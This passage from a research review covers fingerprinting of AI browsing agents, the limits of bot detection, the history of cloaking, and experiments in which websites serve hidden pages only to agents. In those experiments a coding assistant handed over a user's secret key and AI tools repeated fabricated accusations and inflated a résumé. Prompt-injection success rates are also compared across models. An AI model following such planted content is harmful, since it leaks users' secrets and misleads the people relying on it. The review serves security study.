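Blocking the two most revealing types of question cut LLMmap's accuracy by more than half. Switching to other questions restored it to about its former level, and accuracy reached about 90% with 30 everyday requests picked at random. Pasquini and colleagues conclude that an application probably can't hide its model completely and remain useful, because any answer carries some information about the model.

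This method needs an application that answers questions, such as a customer-service chatbot, but a browsing agent normally reports to its user, not to the site it visits. *CAPTA* (2026) extends the method to agents by adding a separate verification step to their interactions with an online service, and tests it on four agents across several tasks.

Defenders can use the same idea against hostile agents. *Say Shibboleth* (2026) describes a decoy service meant for agents that carry out attacks. When the agents had to declare their model before they could connect, they named the right one in 14 of 15 runs. When the request was in a hidden instruction instead, they named it in none of 30 runs.

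Someone who can see neither the page nor the agent's answers may still be able to identify the agent from its network traffic. In *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis*, Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025) considered an eavesdropper on the connection between a user and an agent service, such as whoever runs the Wi-Fi network. Encryption hides the messages but not the size and timing of the packets that carry them. For example, an agent that generates an image produces a short exchange of text, a pause and then a large burst of data. Their system, AgentPrint, used such patterns to identify which of 50 agent applications a person was using, with an F1 score of 0.87.

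AgentPrint identifies the application, such as a tool for diagnosing diseases, and not the model inside it, so it mainly threatens the user's privacy. Zhang and colleagues used the mix of applications a person uses to guess which of 12 occupational groups the person belonged to. The right group was among their top three guesses for 74% of simulated users and 69% of 49 real ones, compared with 25% for random guesses.

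### From identification to a tailored attack

Lugoloobi and colleagues argue that a site that knows an agent's model could choose an injection known to work on that model and show it only to that agent. They did not build such an attack. They tested only the identification, and they assumed that the site had already separated agents from people.

There is good evidence that some models are much easier to redirect than others. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made 272,000 attempts to trick 13 models into a harmful action without the user noticing. The success rate ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Real attackers would probably succeed less often, because the participants could read the agent's whole conversation with its user.

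In *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents*, Korgul, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested six models on copies of sites such as Amazon and Gmail. The agents clicked on a planted link or button in 13% of runs with GPT-5 and 43% with DeepSeek-R1. Claims that others had already done the same and appeals to consistency worked most often on GPT-5, while appeals to authority worked most often on DeepSeek-R1. Developers have since replaced most of these models, so the rates themselves are out of date.

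These differences would matter less if one injection worked on nearly every model, and both studies suggest that some come close. The 44 attacks that beat Claude Opus 4.5 in the competition's follow-up tests had success rates of 44% to 81% on the other models. Korgul and colleagues found that injections effective against GPT-5 also beat the other models 82.5% of the time on average. An attacker with such an injection can show it to every agent and has little need to know which model each one uses.

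However, attacks that worked on weak models rarely worked on strong ones. None of the attacks taken from Qwen3 VL, one of the easier models to redirect, succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5. An attacker with only weak injections who knew which model each visitor used could target the vulnerable ones and avoid those that might resist the injection and warn the user. The competition results may overstate how well attacks transfer, because participants could take an attack that had worked on one model and adapt it to another.

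Whether tailoring pays can be put as a simple inequality. Let *a* be the share of visits in which the site identifies the model correctly, *t* the success rate of a tailored attack on the right model, *w* its success rate on the wrong one, and *g* the success rate of the best general attack. Tailoring helps if

*a* × *t* + (1 − *a*) × *w* > *g*.

Suppose a site identifies the model correctly three times in four, and a tailored attack never works on the wrong model. Tailoring then helps only if the attack's success rate on the right model (*t*) is more than a third higher than a generic attack's success rate (*g*). Lugoloobi and colleagues' results give a rough value for the rate of correct identification (*a*) under laboratory conditions. None of these studies measured the other three rates together on browsing agents.

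Pasquini and colleagues come closest to showing the whole attack. In a simulation on their own computers, they used LLMmap to identify a small open model behind a chat application with web search. They then optimised an injection against a local copy of the model and placed it on a test page, and the application followed it. This shows that the steps can be combined. But they identified the model by questioning it, which a site can't normally do with a visiting agent. They also didn't try an untailored injection for comparison, though they cite earlier studies in which tailored attacks did better. The optimisation required a copy of the model, which an attacker can download only if the model is open. For closed models, they suggest that the attacker could test injections through the company's public interface.

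Correctly identifying the model might not be enough for an injection to work, because the harness and the developer's safeguards also affect the outcome. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) gives the variety of harnesses and safeguards as a reason for testing injections from real web pages on a summarising task rather than on complete agents.

An attacker may gain more from knowing the agent's task than its model. Korgul and colleagues found that injections that referred to the agent's task succeeded up to nearly six times as often as general ones. A shop can often infer the task without a classifier, for example from a search for a wireless mouse.

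Lugoloobi and colleagues also suggest that a site could mislead only one company's agents, or show confusing pages to an expensive model so that it uses more computation and the user pays more. They tested neither idea. An inspector who checked such a site with a different model would see nothing wrong, provided the site identified both models correctly.

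## How detection holds up outside the laboratory

The near-perfect laboratory scores come from classifiers trained on the same agents doing the same tasks. An airline that installed FP-Agent would have to detect agents other than the seven in its training data, on pages unlike those in the three test tasks, and tell them apart from customers who, unlike the people in the study, are not undergraduates. It would also have to decide how long to watch a visitor before acting.

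### Unfamiliar tasks and agents

Wang and colleagues tested how well their classifier works on a new task by training it on two of the three tasks and testing it on the third, repeating this for each task.

| Task left out of the training data | F1 from behaviour alone | F1 from behaviour and browser fingerprint |
|---|---|---|
| Forum reply | 0.80 | 0.93 |
| Shopping | 0.74 | 0.97 |
| Flight booking | 0.63 | 0.97 |

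The researchers expected behaviour-based detection to do worse, because the tasks call for partly different actions. A classifier trained only on an agent writing a forum post and filling a shopping cart has little information about how that agent handles a long booking form. The scores are averages over people and seven agents, so part of the drop may come from mistaking one agent for another. Those errors matter less if a site only needs to tell people from agents.

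The combined score held up because a browser fingerprint doesn't depend on the task. But each student did all three tasks on their own computer, and the agents used the same machines throughout, so nearly every computer in the test was also in the training data. A live site constantly receives visitors on computers that weren't in the training data, so the combined score would probably fall further there.

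The experiment didn't test FP-Agent on an unfamiliar agent. FP-Agent has to give every visitor one of eight labels, so it would give a new agent the label of the known visitor it most resembled, which could be a person. Wang and colleagues think that some differences between people and agents, such as the missing pointer trail, may extend to agents they didn't study. That is plausible, but three of the four detectors that Choudhary and colleagues trained without any agents mistook at least 30% of agent visits for human ones. Once a site knows that a new agent exists, it can record the agent's visits and retrain the detector to recognize it.

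### Deciding on the first request

A site also needs time to observe behaviour. Wang and colleagues cut their recordings to lengths between 5 seconds and 3 minutes, counted from the visitor's first action, and measured the classifier's score at each length. The score levelled off after about three minutes when the classifier used behaviour alone, and after about one minute when it also used browser fingerprints.

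Most of the agents finished a task within three minutes. A site that relied on behaviour alone would therefore reach full accuracy at about the time the agent finished booking a flight. The site could still hold the booking for a further check, but the agent would already have seen the fares page. An agent that reads one fare and leaves might never do enough for the site to judge it.

When the first request arrives, the site has only the network address, the TLS handshake and the request headers. Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues (2026), in *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot*, measured how much a site can learn without observing behaviour. In January and February 2026 they sent six agents and several older automation tools to a set of test sites, which they also visited in person. They trained a classifier to identify which tool made each visit, or whether the visitor was a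 person.

| Evidence | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| TLS handshake | 45% |
| Network address | 60% |
| Address and handshake | 81% |
| Browser fingerprint, including headers | 93% |
| All of these | 99% |

Most of the browser fingerprint comes from scripts that run after the page has loaded, so 81% is a rough guide to how well a site can identify visitors before it responds, though the headers would help somewhat. The address and handshake together identified every cloud agent. The errors were among tools on the researchers' own computers, which shared an address and often had the same handshake as an ordinary browser running there.

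The people in this experiment used the same two Linux computers as the local agents. This avoids a weakness of FP-Agent, whose classifier could have recognised students by their computers. But with only those two computers, the experiment captured little of the variety among real visitors, so the 99% is weak evidence of how often the classifier would mistake other people for agents. The classifier may also have learned how the researchers had set up each tool's browser on those two machines.

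### Tests of defences that sites already use

Wang and colleagues compared FP-Agent with two free controls from Cloudflare. One lets a site block particular AI crawlers and assistants by name, and the other blocks AI crawlers in general. With both switched on, six of the seven agents still completed their tasks, and only Manus could not. It is listed in Cloudflare's directory of verified bots, so Cloudflare probably blocked it because it had identified itself.

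Cloudflare blocked some traffic connected with three of the other agents. While Claude for Chrome and Comet were working, their companies' servers sent separate requests under the names ClaudeBot and Perplexity-User, which Cloudflare blocked. The agents themselves ran in a browser on the researchers' computers and kept working. Cloudflare also blocked some requests from ChatGPT-User, but ChatGPT Agent still finished its task.

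FP-Agent recognised all seven agents, but the comparison with Cloudflare's controls favours it. Wang and colleagues had trained FP-Agent on those agents on that website, while Cloudflare's controls have to work on any site without such preparation.

Fayolle and colleagues tested a wider range of defences. Besides robots.txt and a filter on User-Agent strings, they tried Anubis, which makes the visitor's browser complete a computation before entering, and two products that usually check a visitor without showing a puzzle, Google's reCAPTCHA v3 and Cloudflare's Turnstile. They also tried a CAPTCHA from the company Prosopo and Cloudflare's free bot controls. They ran the six agents in 16 set-ups, with different models and settings.

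| Defence | Agent set-ups stopped, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| robots.txt | 0 |
| User-Agent filter | 0 |
| Anubis | 0 |
| Turnstile | 2 |
| Cloudflare's free bot controls | 3 |
| reCAPTCHA v3 | 6 |
| Prosopo CAPTCHA | 12, including 2 that ran out of time |
| robots.txt, User-Agent filter, Turnstile and Cloudflare's free controls together | 6 |
| robots.txt, User-Agent filter, Prosopo and Anubis together | 12 |

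The agent OpenClaw passed every defence with both models it used, and Claude for Chrome did so with one of its two. Some agents offer a "stealth" mode meant to avoid detection, but in these tests it often made them easier to detect because its changes to the browser contradicted one another.

Both groups tested only Cloudflare's free bot controls. Fayolle and colleagues write that the paid versions offer more settings but use the same detection technology. In their test, even the download tool curl passed the free controls while identifying itself as curl. They attribute this to the good reputation of their university's network, so the same controls might stop more visitors from other networks.

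An agent that gets through may still have been detected. Fayolle and colleagues could identify every tool from the data they collected, including those that passed all the defences. *Detecting Bot Detection* (2026) draws the same distinction for live websites, many of which run detection scripts but don't necessarily block anyone. A site may only be counting its automated visitors, or may have set a high threshold to avoid turning away customers.

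Tests on older bots show how much a detection rate depends on the bots in the sample. *FP-Inconsistent* (2024) tested two detectors on about 507,000 visits to a test site, bought from 20 services that sell automated traffic. DataDome, a commercial detector, caught 55% of the visits, and BotD, an open-source one, caught 47%. DataDome's rate ranged from 3% to 97% depending on the seller. These figures predate most browsing agents, and both products have probably changed since.

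### Small error rates on a large site

Suppose a site receives a million visits, 2% of them from agents. Its detector catches 99% of the agents and wrongly flags 1% of the people. It then flags 19,800 agents and 9,800 people, so about a third of its flags are wrong.

The detector could flag no more than 200 of the 980,000 human visits, or about one in 4,900, if only one flag in a hundred is to be wrong. To show this accuracy, researchers would need to test it on nearly 15,000 independent human visits without an error, by the same rule of thumb that gave a limit of about 3% for FP-Agent's 109 human test sessions. None of the laboratory studies had close to that many visits from its own participants.

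The harm to the 9,800 people depends on what the site does next. They won't notice if it only counts agents for its statistics, but if it blocks these people, it loses customers. As a compromise, *FP-Inconsistent* recommends showing flagged visitors a CAPTCHA and storing the result in a cookie so that they don't have to solve another one on every visit. Most people would then face a short delay instead of being blocked. But some people can't solve the CAPTCHA, and some agents can, as four of the 16 set-ups did with Prosopo's. Those tests used models from early 2026 or before, so a current agent may well do better.

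### Who bears the errors

False alarms don't affect all visitors equally. An average error rate of 1% could mean that every person has a small chance of being turned away, or that a site turns away one small group nearly every time. The evidence points towards the second pattern for people who use privacy tools or unusual browsers. The detection rules in *FP-Inconsistent*, which look for contradictions in a browser's fingerprint, flagged about 3% of 2,206 requests from students, but they flagged every request from Tor, a browser that hides its user's location by routing traffic through other computers.

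DataDome's detector also flagged every request from Tor and 41% of those from Brave, a browser that alters parts of its fingerprint to prevent tracking. BotD flagged none from either browser. The experiment used only a few devices, so 41% is not a reliable estimate for all Brave users, but it does show that measures people take to avoid tracking can make them look like bots.

Cloudflare's documentation page *Supported browsers* likewise warns that ad blockers and fingerprinting protection can interfere with its checks, and that VPN extensions, which route a person's traffic through another network, may trigger extra checks. According to TechRadar's *Cloudflare admits security tool is blocking some challenger browsers*, the company acknowledged in March 2025 that its system was blocking some people from websites because they used lesser-known browsers. Those affected included users of Pale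 Moon, Falkon, SeaMonkey and some versions of Firefox.

Such an error can affect a person on site after site, because many sites use the same company's checks. Fayolle and colleagues cite an estimate that 22.7% of websites used Cloudflare in May 2026, although not all of them use its bot checks. Cloudflare has since started a programme to work with the developers of less common browsers. When it announced the programme, the company conceded that rules based only on how most browsers behave could exclude legitimate users, but said that looser rules would make abuse easier.

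Internet providers that are short of IP addresses may put hundreds or thousands of subscribers behind a single address. This is common in much of Africa and in Central and Southeast Asia, partly because North American and European organisations received most of the large blocks of addresses decades ago. In *One IP address, many users*, Giotsas and Fayed found that Cloudflare customers' sites limited the rate of requests from shared addresses three times as often as from others, although the typical share of bot requests was almost the same, at 4.8% and 4.7%.

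Giotsas and Fayed, who did this work for Cloudflare, found no such bias in the company's own bot scores. They think the difference arises because many people share one address, and their ordinary requests together exceed a limit the site intended for a single visitor. This is a fault of rules based on addresses rather than of agent detection as such. Still, a site that limits requests per address to stop agents would slow down these people too.

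The best evidence on how detection affects people with disabilities concerns CAPTCHAs. *ThermoCAPTCHA* (2026) notes that puzzle-based CAPTCHAs still cause difficulties for people with impaired vision. Smashing Magazine's *The Accessibility Problem With Authentication Methods Like CAPTCHA* (2025) cites a 2023–24 survey by the web accessibility organisation WebAIM, in which screen-reader users ranked CAPTCHAs as the most problematic item on the web. CAPTCHAs had held that position with little change for over a decade. Audio versions help some blind users but can exclude people who are deaf or hard of hearing. A site that follows every false alarm with a puzzle therefore places the greatest burden on people who already have the most trouble with puzzles.

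Behavioural detection could also mistake blind people for agents. Many blind people operate a browser from the keyboard and leave little or no pointer trail, which the laboratory classifiers treated as a sign of an agent. Wang and colleagues don't mention whether any of their students used a screen reader, so their results can't show how often such mistakes would happen.

A disabled visitor may also use an agent. In WebAIM's *Screen Reader User Survey #11 Results* (2026), 40.6% of 1,780 respondents said they commonly use AI for guidance in performing online tasks. The survey didn't ask whether the AI operated the browser for them, and its sample may not represent all screen-reader users. But some of them could come to depend on an agent for sites that are hard to use with a screen reader, and a site that correctly detected and blocked the agent would shut them out too.

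### How long a detector stays accurate

Detectors also become outdated as agents change. Fayolle and colleagues noticed that the behaviour and implementation of several tools changed within four months. Wang and colleagues fixed the versions of the two open-source agents they tested, but could not control updates to the commercial ones. Most of the commercial agents stayed much the same during the experiment, but ChatGPT Agent's browser fingerprint changed several times.

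Some traits last longer. Both groups found that ChatGPT Agent reported 13 processor cores and a screen of 1280 by 960 pixels, so a detector built by one group could have used these traits to recognise the agent in the other group's data. But OpenAI could change both simply by running the agent on different computers.

The behavioural evidence is similarly fragile because much of it comes from the agents' automation software, as Choudhary and colleagues found. If developers adopt another way of operating the browser, many agents could lose the same distinguishing trait at once. Retraining the detector on their visits would help only if the agents still differed from people in some other way.

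None of the seven agents in FP-Agent appeared to be trying to hide. *Are Web Agents Still Detectable?* (Nilforushan, Sugiura and colleagues, 2026) reports a stress test in which a disguised agent got past the defences in 89% of cases on a set of 80 tasks on protected sites. A detector's high scores on ordinary agents are therefore a poor guide to how it would perform against an operator determined to avoid it.

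A detector can be useful even if determined operators can get past it. *Personhood credentials* (2024) points out that many services use CAPTCHAs to make abuse unprofitable rather than impossible. Browsing agents cost more to run than simple scripts because they need a language model and a full browser. Fayolle and colleagues think this cost currently limits large-scale use of agents to well-funded operators, but they expect the cost to fall.

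Stricter detection becomes less attractive as agents behave more like people, because a site that lowers its threshold to catch more agents also flags more people. *Personhood credentials* warned in 2024 that websites might eventually have to restrict a substantial part of genuine human activity to reduce abuse by AI significantly.

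## Cloaking before AI agents: search spam and phishing

Long before browsing agents existed, some websites chose what to serve by checking who was asking, a practice known as cloaking. *Cloak and Dagger* (Wang, Savage and Voelker, 2011) traces the term in search marketing back to at least 1999. A page full of the words people search for ranks well, but scammers earned money from a different page, so they served the first to the search engine's crawler and the second to people.

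In May 2011 the researchers searched Google for a celebrity's name and the word "twitter". The eighth result and Google's preview of it both seemed to be about her. When they clicked on the result from a Windows computer, a chain of redirects took them to a fake antivirus offer. When they requested the same URL under a crawler's name, the site sent them to its harmless home page. The site served the celebrity page to visitors from Google's own IP addresses, the scam to searchers, and the home page to anyone who only claimed to be a crawler.

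Some sites also checked how a visitor had arrived by reading the referrer, a header that normally names the page where the user clicked the link. In *Detecting Stealth Web Pages That Use Click-Through Cloaking*, Wang and Ma (2006) studied spam that appeared only to people who came from a search result. An investigator who typed in the address would not see the spam, and neither would the owner of a hacked site who visited it directly.

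### Separating cloaking from ordinary change

A simple test for cloaking is to request a page once as a browser and once as a crawler, then compare the copies. A difference doesn't prove cloaking, because pages also change between visits.

Baoning Wu and Brian Davison dealt with this in 2005, in the earliest study of cloaking that Wang, Savage and Voelker knew of. They downloaded 250,000 pages twice under each identity and counted the words that appeared in one copy but not in another. What mattered was the excess:

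excess = difference(browser, crawler) − difference(crawler, crawler)

Suppose two crawler visits to an airline's page return copies that differ by 30 words because the special offers have changed. If a browser's copy differs from a crawler's by 34 words, changes in the offers would account for all but four of them.

A positive excess was weak evidence of cloaking. It flagged 23,475 pages, but after checking samples by hand, Wu and Davison estimated that only about 7,800 of the flagged pages were cloaked, or 3% of the full set. About one in six flagged pages was cloaked where the excess was five words or fewer, compared with nine in ten where it was above 1,280 words.

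Even when a site does serve crawlers and browsers different content, the difference doesn't reveal the motive. The two researchers found such differences in 9% of pages that ranked highly for popular searches. They judged 100 of these pages by hand and concluded that 33 were meant to manipulate rankings, while 35 differed for acceptable reasons, such as leaving advertisements out of the crawler's version. They couldn't classify the other 32. Wu and Davison, in *Detecting Semantic Cloaking on the Web*, later added a classifier to separate deceptive pages from those that merely differed.

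Wang, Savage and Voelker discounted ordinary changes in other ways. They first discarded the almost 90% of pages whose two copies were nearly identical. Next they compared the person's copy with the excerpt shown under the search result, which records what the search engine's crawler had seen. Finally they compared how the page's elements were arranged in each copy, because a blog's text may change daily while its layout stays the same. Of 317 flagged Google results they checked, 29 turned out to be benign.

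*Cloak of Visibility* (Invernizzi, Thomas and colleagues, 2016) measured how much each page ordinarily varied between visits by the same kind of visitor. The study loaded every page three times with each of 11 visitor profiles, which ranged from a simple program with Googlebot's name and a Google IP address to Chrome on a mobile phone network. Its classifier used the differences between profiles, both on their own and divided by the differences between repeat visits with the same profile. It classified 95.5% of 94,946 labelled pages correctly, wrongly flagged 0.9% of the ordinary pages and missed 18% of those labelled as cloaked.

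Some false alarms arose because Cloudflare had blocked a few visits and returned a page that read "checking your browser", which the classifier mislabeled as a scammer's decoy. Many of the missed pages were counterfeit shops whose servers failed at random. Two visits with the same profile therefore differed as much as visits with different profiles, and the correction for ordinary variation removed the signal of cloaking.

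An attacker could also escape notice by changing very little. Invernizzi and colleagues thought this would bring a scammer less business, because a small new button or link attracts fewer clicks from people. An attack on an agent may not have that drawback, since a single added sentence could be enough to mislead it. On a news page, that sentence would be hard to distinguish from the day's ordinary changes.

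Studies of agents still need the correction. In 2026, Chen and colleagues compared the pages served to agents with those served to browsers. Without the correction, they would have flagged 7.2% of sites by chance.

### How common cloaking was, and what triggered it

From March to August 2011, Wang, Savage and Voelker checked more than 47 million search results. The share of cloaked pages depended heavily on what people were searching for. The table gives averages for the top 100 results. The averages for trending topics cover the period up to early May.

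| Search terms | Google | Yahoo | Bing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trending topics | 1.1% | 0.8% | 0.25% |
| Pharmaceuticals | 9.4% | 7.7% | 4.0% |

On Google, 61% of the results for "viagra 50mg canada" were cloaked, compared with 7% for the median drug search. Nearly 40% of the cloaked results for trending topics left Google's top 100 within a day, twice the rate for results in general. Google may have detected the cloaking, or the pages may have dropped for other reasons. But more than 80% of the cloaked pages were still cloaked a week later.

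Invernizzi and colleagues found cloaking in 11.7% of Google results for luxury goods and 4.9% of Google ads for health products and mobile software. If their classifier's error rates also held for the ads, its false alarms and misses would roughly cancel out.

They also bought ten cloaking programs on underground forums, for $167 to $13,188 each, and examined how they worked. The six most sophisticated all checked the visitor's network address, User-Agent string and referrer. Four looked up the domain name registered for the address, four checked the visitor's country, and three tested whether the visitor ran scripts. Two required a sequence of actions, such as a visit followed shortly by a click.

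Operators could buy lists of the IP addresses of visitors they wanted to deceive. One subscription list, updated twice a day, cost $350 a year and covered 54,166 addresses, mostly those of search engine crawlers. Another list covered more than 51 million addresses, including those of security companies, cloud providers and universities. The cloaking programs made little use of detailed browser fingerprints. Invernizzi and colleagues think the programs' developers had no reason to add them while simpler checks worked.

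The most common check on live pages was whether the visitor ran scripts. According to the paper, 49.6% of cloaked ads and 22.4% of cloaked search results used this check, but the researchers' slides put search results at about half and ads at a quarter. Fewer pages waited for a click (18.0% of cloaked ads and 10.6% of cloaked search results). About one in seven cloaked search results sent the crawler an error instead of a decoy page.

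Both groups chose search terms that scammers favour, so their figures don't describe the web as a whole. *UA-Radar* (2023) took a broader sample of 270,048 pages on 11,252 domains, and loaded them with three browsers and two User-Agent strings. Before any scripts ran, every page was similar across these visits. Scripts could still change a page after it loads, and the study used only the names of ordinary browsers, so it can't show how sites treat crawlers or agents. But it does make it unlikely that a site that sends a different page to a visitor with an agent's name is just tailoring its pages to each browser.

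### Phishing pages that wait for a person

A phishing page imitates a bank or another trusted service to steal passwords. The Anti-Phishing Working Group, an industry body, identified more than a million such pages in 2024 (Nahapetyan et al., *Characterizing Phishing Pages by JavaScript Capabilities*, 2025). Browsers warn users about known phishing pages and depend largely on automated scanners to find them. A page that shows scanners something harmless can therefore stay in use longer.

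Zhang, Oest and colleagues (2021), in *CrawlPhish*, studied phishing pages that use a script in the visitor's browser to decide what to show. Because the browser has to download the script, the researchers could examine it without visiting the page in several disguises. They ran every branch of the script, whether or not its conditions were met, and took a screenshot of each outcome. If an outcome looked clearly different from the page's normal appearance, they counted the page as cloaked. On 4,000 sites labelled by hand, the method wrongly flagged 1.45% of the uncloaked sites and missed 1.75% of the cloaked ones.

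Of 112,005 phishing sites collected in 2018 and 2019, 31.3% used this kind of cloaking. The share rose from 23.3% in 2018 to 33.7% in 2019. Someone had already reported all of these sites, so the count may miss sites that hid more successfully. The method also can't detect cloaking in which the server decides what to show.

More than half of the cloaked sites waited for a human action, such as moving the mouse, closing a pop-up window or clicking on a fake CAPTCHA. To test whether this works, Zhang, Oest and colleagues set up 150 imitation PayPal pages with three such checks and reported them to Google, PayPal and other organisations that combat phishing. A week later, Chrome and Opera had blocked none. Microsoft Edge had blocked 21, but only because their disguised code resembled malware.

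The checks would also have to let victims through. The researchers put the same three checks in front of a harmless message and asked people what they saw. All 879 participants got past the check for mouse movement, and 97.7% got past the fake CAPTCHA. Only 42.6% saw the message when they first had to allow notifications from the site, so a phisher using that check would lose more than half of the potential victims.

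Newer scanners imitate human visitors more closely. *PhishParrot* (2025) uses a language model to choose a suitable browser profile for each suspicious address. *TraceScope* (2026) uses an agent to work through CAPTCHAs and other obstacles until the page's purpose is clear.

A user's own browsing agent might fail the same checks as a scanner. If the user asked the agent whether a link was safe, the agent could receive a harmless page and say yes, and the user would then open the link and find a fake login form. None of these studies tested this scenario, but it could happen without any change to the phishing page.

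### Who sees the harmful page

Agent-targeted cloaking reverses the roles of the program and the person.

| Practice | What the program receives | What the person receives |
|---|---|---|
| Search spam | A page written to rank well | A scam or a counterfeit shop |
| Phishing | A harmless page | A fake login form |
| Hostile agent-targeted cloaking | A misleading or harmful page | The ordinary page |

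Search spammers and phishers had to show the harmful page to people, because people had the money and the passwords. If an agent can spend money, use passwords or advise its user, an attacker can target the agent without showing the person the page.

Defences that depend on what people see are weaker when people use agents, because someone who has sent an agent usually doesn't visit the page. *TraceScope*, for example, is designed to start when it receives a signal such as a user's report of a suspicious page. Invernizzi and colleagues proposed that search engines attach to each link a short summary of what their crawler saw, so that the user's browser could compare it with the page that opened. *Cloaker Catcher* (Duan, Wang and Lee, 2017) also moved the comparison to the user's side. The last two approaches both use the person's visit as the second view of the page.

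The reversal also makes cloaking harder for outside investigators to find. Wang, Savage and Voelker could not run their main crawl from Google's addresses, so a site could detect that their "Googlebot" was an imitation. They argued that this hardly mattered, because the site had to show its scam to searchers and the researchers could pose as searchers. If the site sent the fake crawler a different page, comparing the two copies would reveal the cloaking, and sending it the scam risked exposing the scam to security scanners. To check this, the researchers also visited about 20,000 cloaked pages through Google Translate, which connects from a Google address. More than half of the pages identified Google's crawler by its address, and the original method had caught all of these.

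The argument fails when the agent is the target. A site can send the harmful page only to visitors from the agent's published addresses, and the ordinary page to everyone else, without missing any of its intended targets. An investigator who copies the agent's name but connects from another address gets the ordinary page. To see the harmful page, the investigator would have to send the real agent.

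## Experiments that serve agents a different page

In 2025 researchers at two security companies built websites that showed AI tools one page and people another. *A Whole New World* (Zychlinski, 2025) describes how such a site obtained a secret key from a coding assistant. In SPLX's *OpenAI's new browser Atlas falls for AI-targeted Cloaking Attack* (2025), such sites changed what AI tools told users about an invented designer and an invented job applicant. Several groups have also tested planted content as a way for site owners to defend against hacking agents and scrapers.

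### What the attacker controls and knows

The attacker in Zychlinski's threat model controls a web server and decides what to send each visitor. The attacker doesn't need to break into the user's computer or the AI company's systems, because the user's request brings the agent to the site. The user may name the site, or the agent may find it through a search.

The attacker also has to know how agents differ from people. It may be enough to know general signs, such as the traces that common automation software leaves in a browser. To target the users of one product, the attacker can use information that its developer publishes about it, as OpenAI does for its bots. The attacker could then exploit anything the agent can access or do for its user. Zychlinski's examples include stealing data, installing malware and manipulating social media.

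The server sends the ordinary page unless it classifies the visitor as an agent with high confidence. People, known security crawlers and visitors it can't classify get the harmless version. If the server fails to recognise an agent, the attacker loses one target, but a person who receives the hostile page may report it. The attacker therefore needs high precision and can accept low recall. High precision is easy to achieve with agents that declare themselves, since hardly anyone browses under the name ChatGPT-User.

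Neither the user nor the agent sees both versions of the page. Security software that scans the user's version finds nothing, as Zychlinski's employer, JFrog, points out in *New Invisible Attack Creates Parallel Poisoned Web Only for AI Agents*. The attacker can also have the agent finish its original task, so the user gets the product summary they wanted and has no reason to look further.

### A coding assistant and a secret key

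Zychlinski's test site offered documentation for an API, an interface through which one program uses another. A person who opened the page saw ordinary documentation, but an agent received a page that required it to authenticate itself with a secret key from the user's computer. The key was in an environment variable, a named value that programs on the computer can read. Developers often store secrets this way. Zychlinski designed the site to supply the real documentation afterwards so that the user would notice nothing.

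The agent was Cursor, a coding assistant that can run commands on its user's machine. Zychlinski ran it with Claude 4 Sonnet, GPT-5 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The attack succeeded in all cases, even though the page spelled out how to retrieve the key, which Zychlinski thought made the request look more suspicious.

The paper doesn't give the number of attempts. If each model was tested once, three successes out of three are compatible with a true success rate as low as 37%, at 95% confidence. The experiment also had no comparison in which every visitor received the same request. An agent that gives its key to a page that only agents see would presumably do the same on a public page. Cloaking hid the request from people, but the experiment provides no evidence that it made agents more likely to comply.

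Cursor was also an unusually good target because it ran on the user's machine and could read the key. A browsing agent in the cloud normally has no such access, though it may be logged in to the user's accounts.

### A designer and five job applicants

SPLX's sites used only the visitor's declared name to decide which page to send. One site was for Zerphina Quortane, a designer SPLX had made up. People saw an ordinary portfolio, but visitors that declared the name of an AI tool received a profile that accused her of sabotaging products and listed invented failures. Atlas and other tools repeated the accusations to their users, and neither ChatGPT nor Perplexity warned of any inconsistency. The tools had little to check the profile against, and they might have been more cautious about a real designer with a long public record.

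For another test, SPLX wrote a job advertisement, a set of criteria and five résumés, each on its own page. Four of the résumés were the same for every visitor. The fifth, in the name of Natalie Carter, showed grander job titles and more leadership experience to AI tools than to people. Atlas scored her 88 out of 100 and ranked her first. SPLX then gave the same model downloaded copies of the résumés that people saw, and she scored 26 and came last.

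The switch from web pages to files probably doesn't explain the change, because the other four applicants got the same scores both times. SPLX reports only one ranking for each condition, so its results don't show how much the scores vary by chance, but a gap of 62 points is unlikely to be chance alone.

The altered résumé contained false claims but no instructions to the model. An applicant could make the same claims on a page shown to every visitor, and they would probably influence the model just as much. Cloaking makes the lie harder to trace, because a recruiter who opened the page to check would find a modest résumé and might conclude that the AI had invented the rest.

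Conditions in both experiments favoured the attacker. The researchers built the sites, sent the agents there and knew each agent's task. None of the agents tried to hide its identity, and SPLX's sites would have sent the human version to any agent that used an ordinary browser's name. The experiments showed that agent-targeted cloaking can work, but they did not measure how often it happens. Chen and colleagues later measured that on live websites.

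### How well newer models resist

The models in Zychlinski's test date from 2025, and some newer ones are much harder to redirect with injected instructions. Anthropic reports its tests of this in the system cards it publishes with new models. The table shows results from 2026, as reported in VentureBeat (Claude Opus 4.6), the online digest *Prompt Injection Robustness* (Claude Mythos Preview) and The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* (Opus 4.8 and Opus 5). Gray Swan is an outside security company.

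| Model | Test | Attempts allowed | Success rate of attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 (February) | Coding in a restricted environment | 200 | 0% |
| Opus 4.6 (February) | Operating a computer through its screen | 1 | 17.8% |
| Opus 4.6 (February) | Operating a computer through its screen | 200 | 78.6%, or 57.1% with extra safeguards |
| Mythos Preview (April) | Operating a computer through its screen | 1 | 0.43% |
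| Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan's benchmark | 15 | 5.5% |
| Opus 5 (July) | Gray Swan's benchmark | 15 | 2.0% |

In Anthropic's browser tests, no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in any of 129 scenarios. By a rule of thumb for tests with no failures, attacks could still succeed in up to about 2.3% of similar scenarios. The result also covers only Anthropic's own software, and another company's harness may lack the same safeguards. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a commentary, reports that resistance improved again in September, although Mythos 5.1 was relatively weak at questioning claims of authorisation it couldn't verify.

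Figures from different system cards are not always comparable. Digital Applied (2026) reports that attacks on coding agents succeeded 0.41% of the time against Anthropic's new models in June, down from 2.09% against Opus 4.8. But the attack success rate against the older Opus 4.6 was 0% in the February coding test, so the June test was probably harder.

An injection that rarely works can still be useful to an attacker, because every agent that visits the website gives it another chance to succeed. If it works once in 1,000 visits, it will succeed about ten times in 10,000. The attacker can also test injections privately on any publicly available model. To account for this when testing an earlier version of its browser extension, Anthropic gave a simulated attacker 100 attempts in each environment and let it combine techniques that had worked before.

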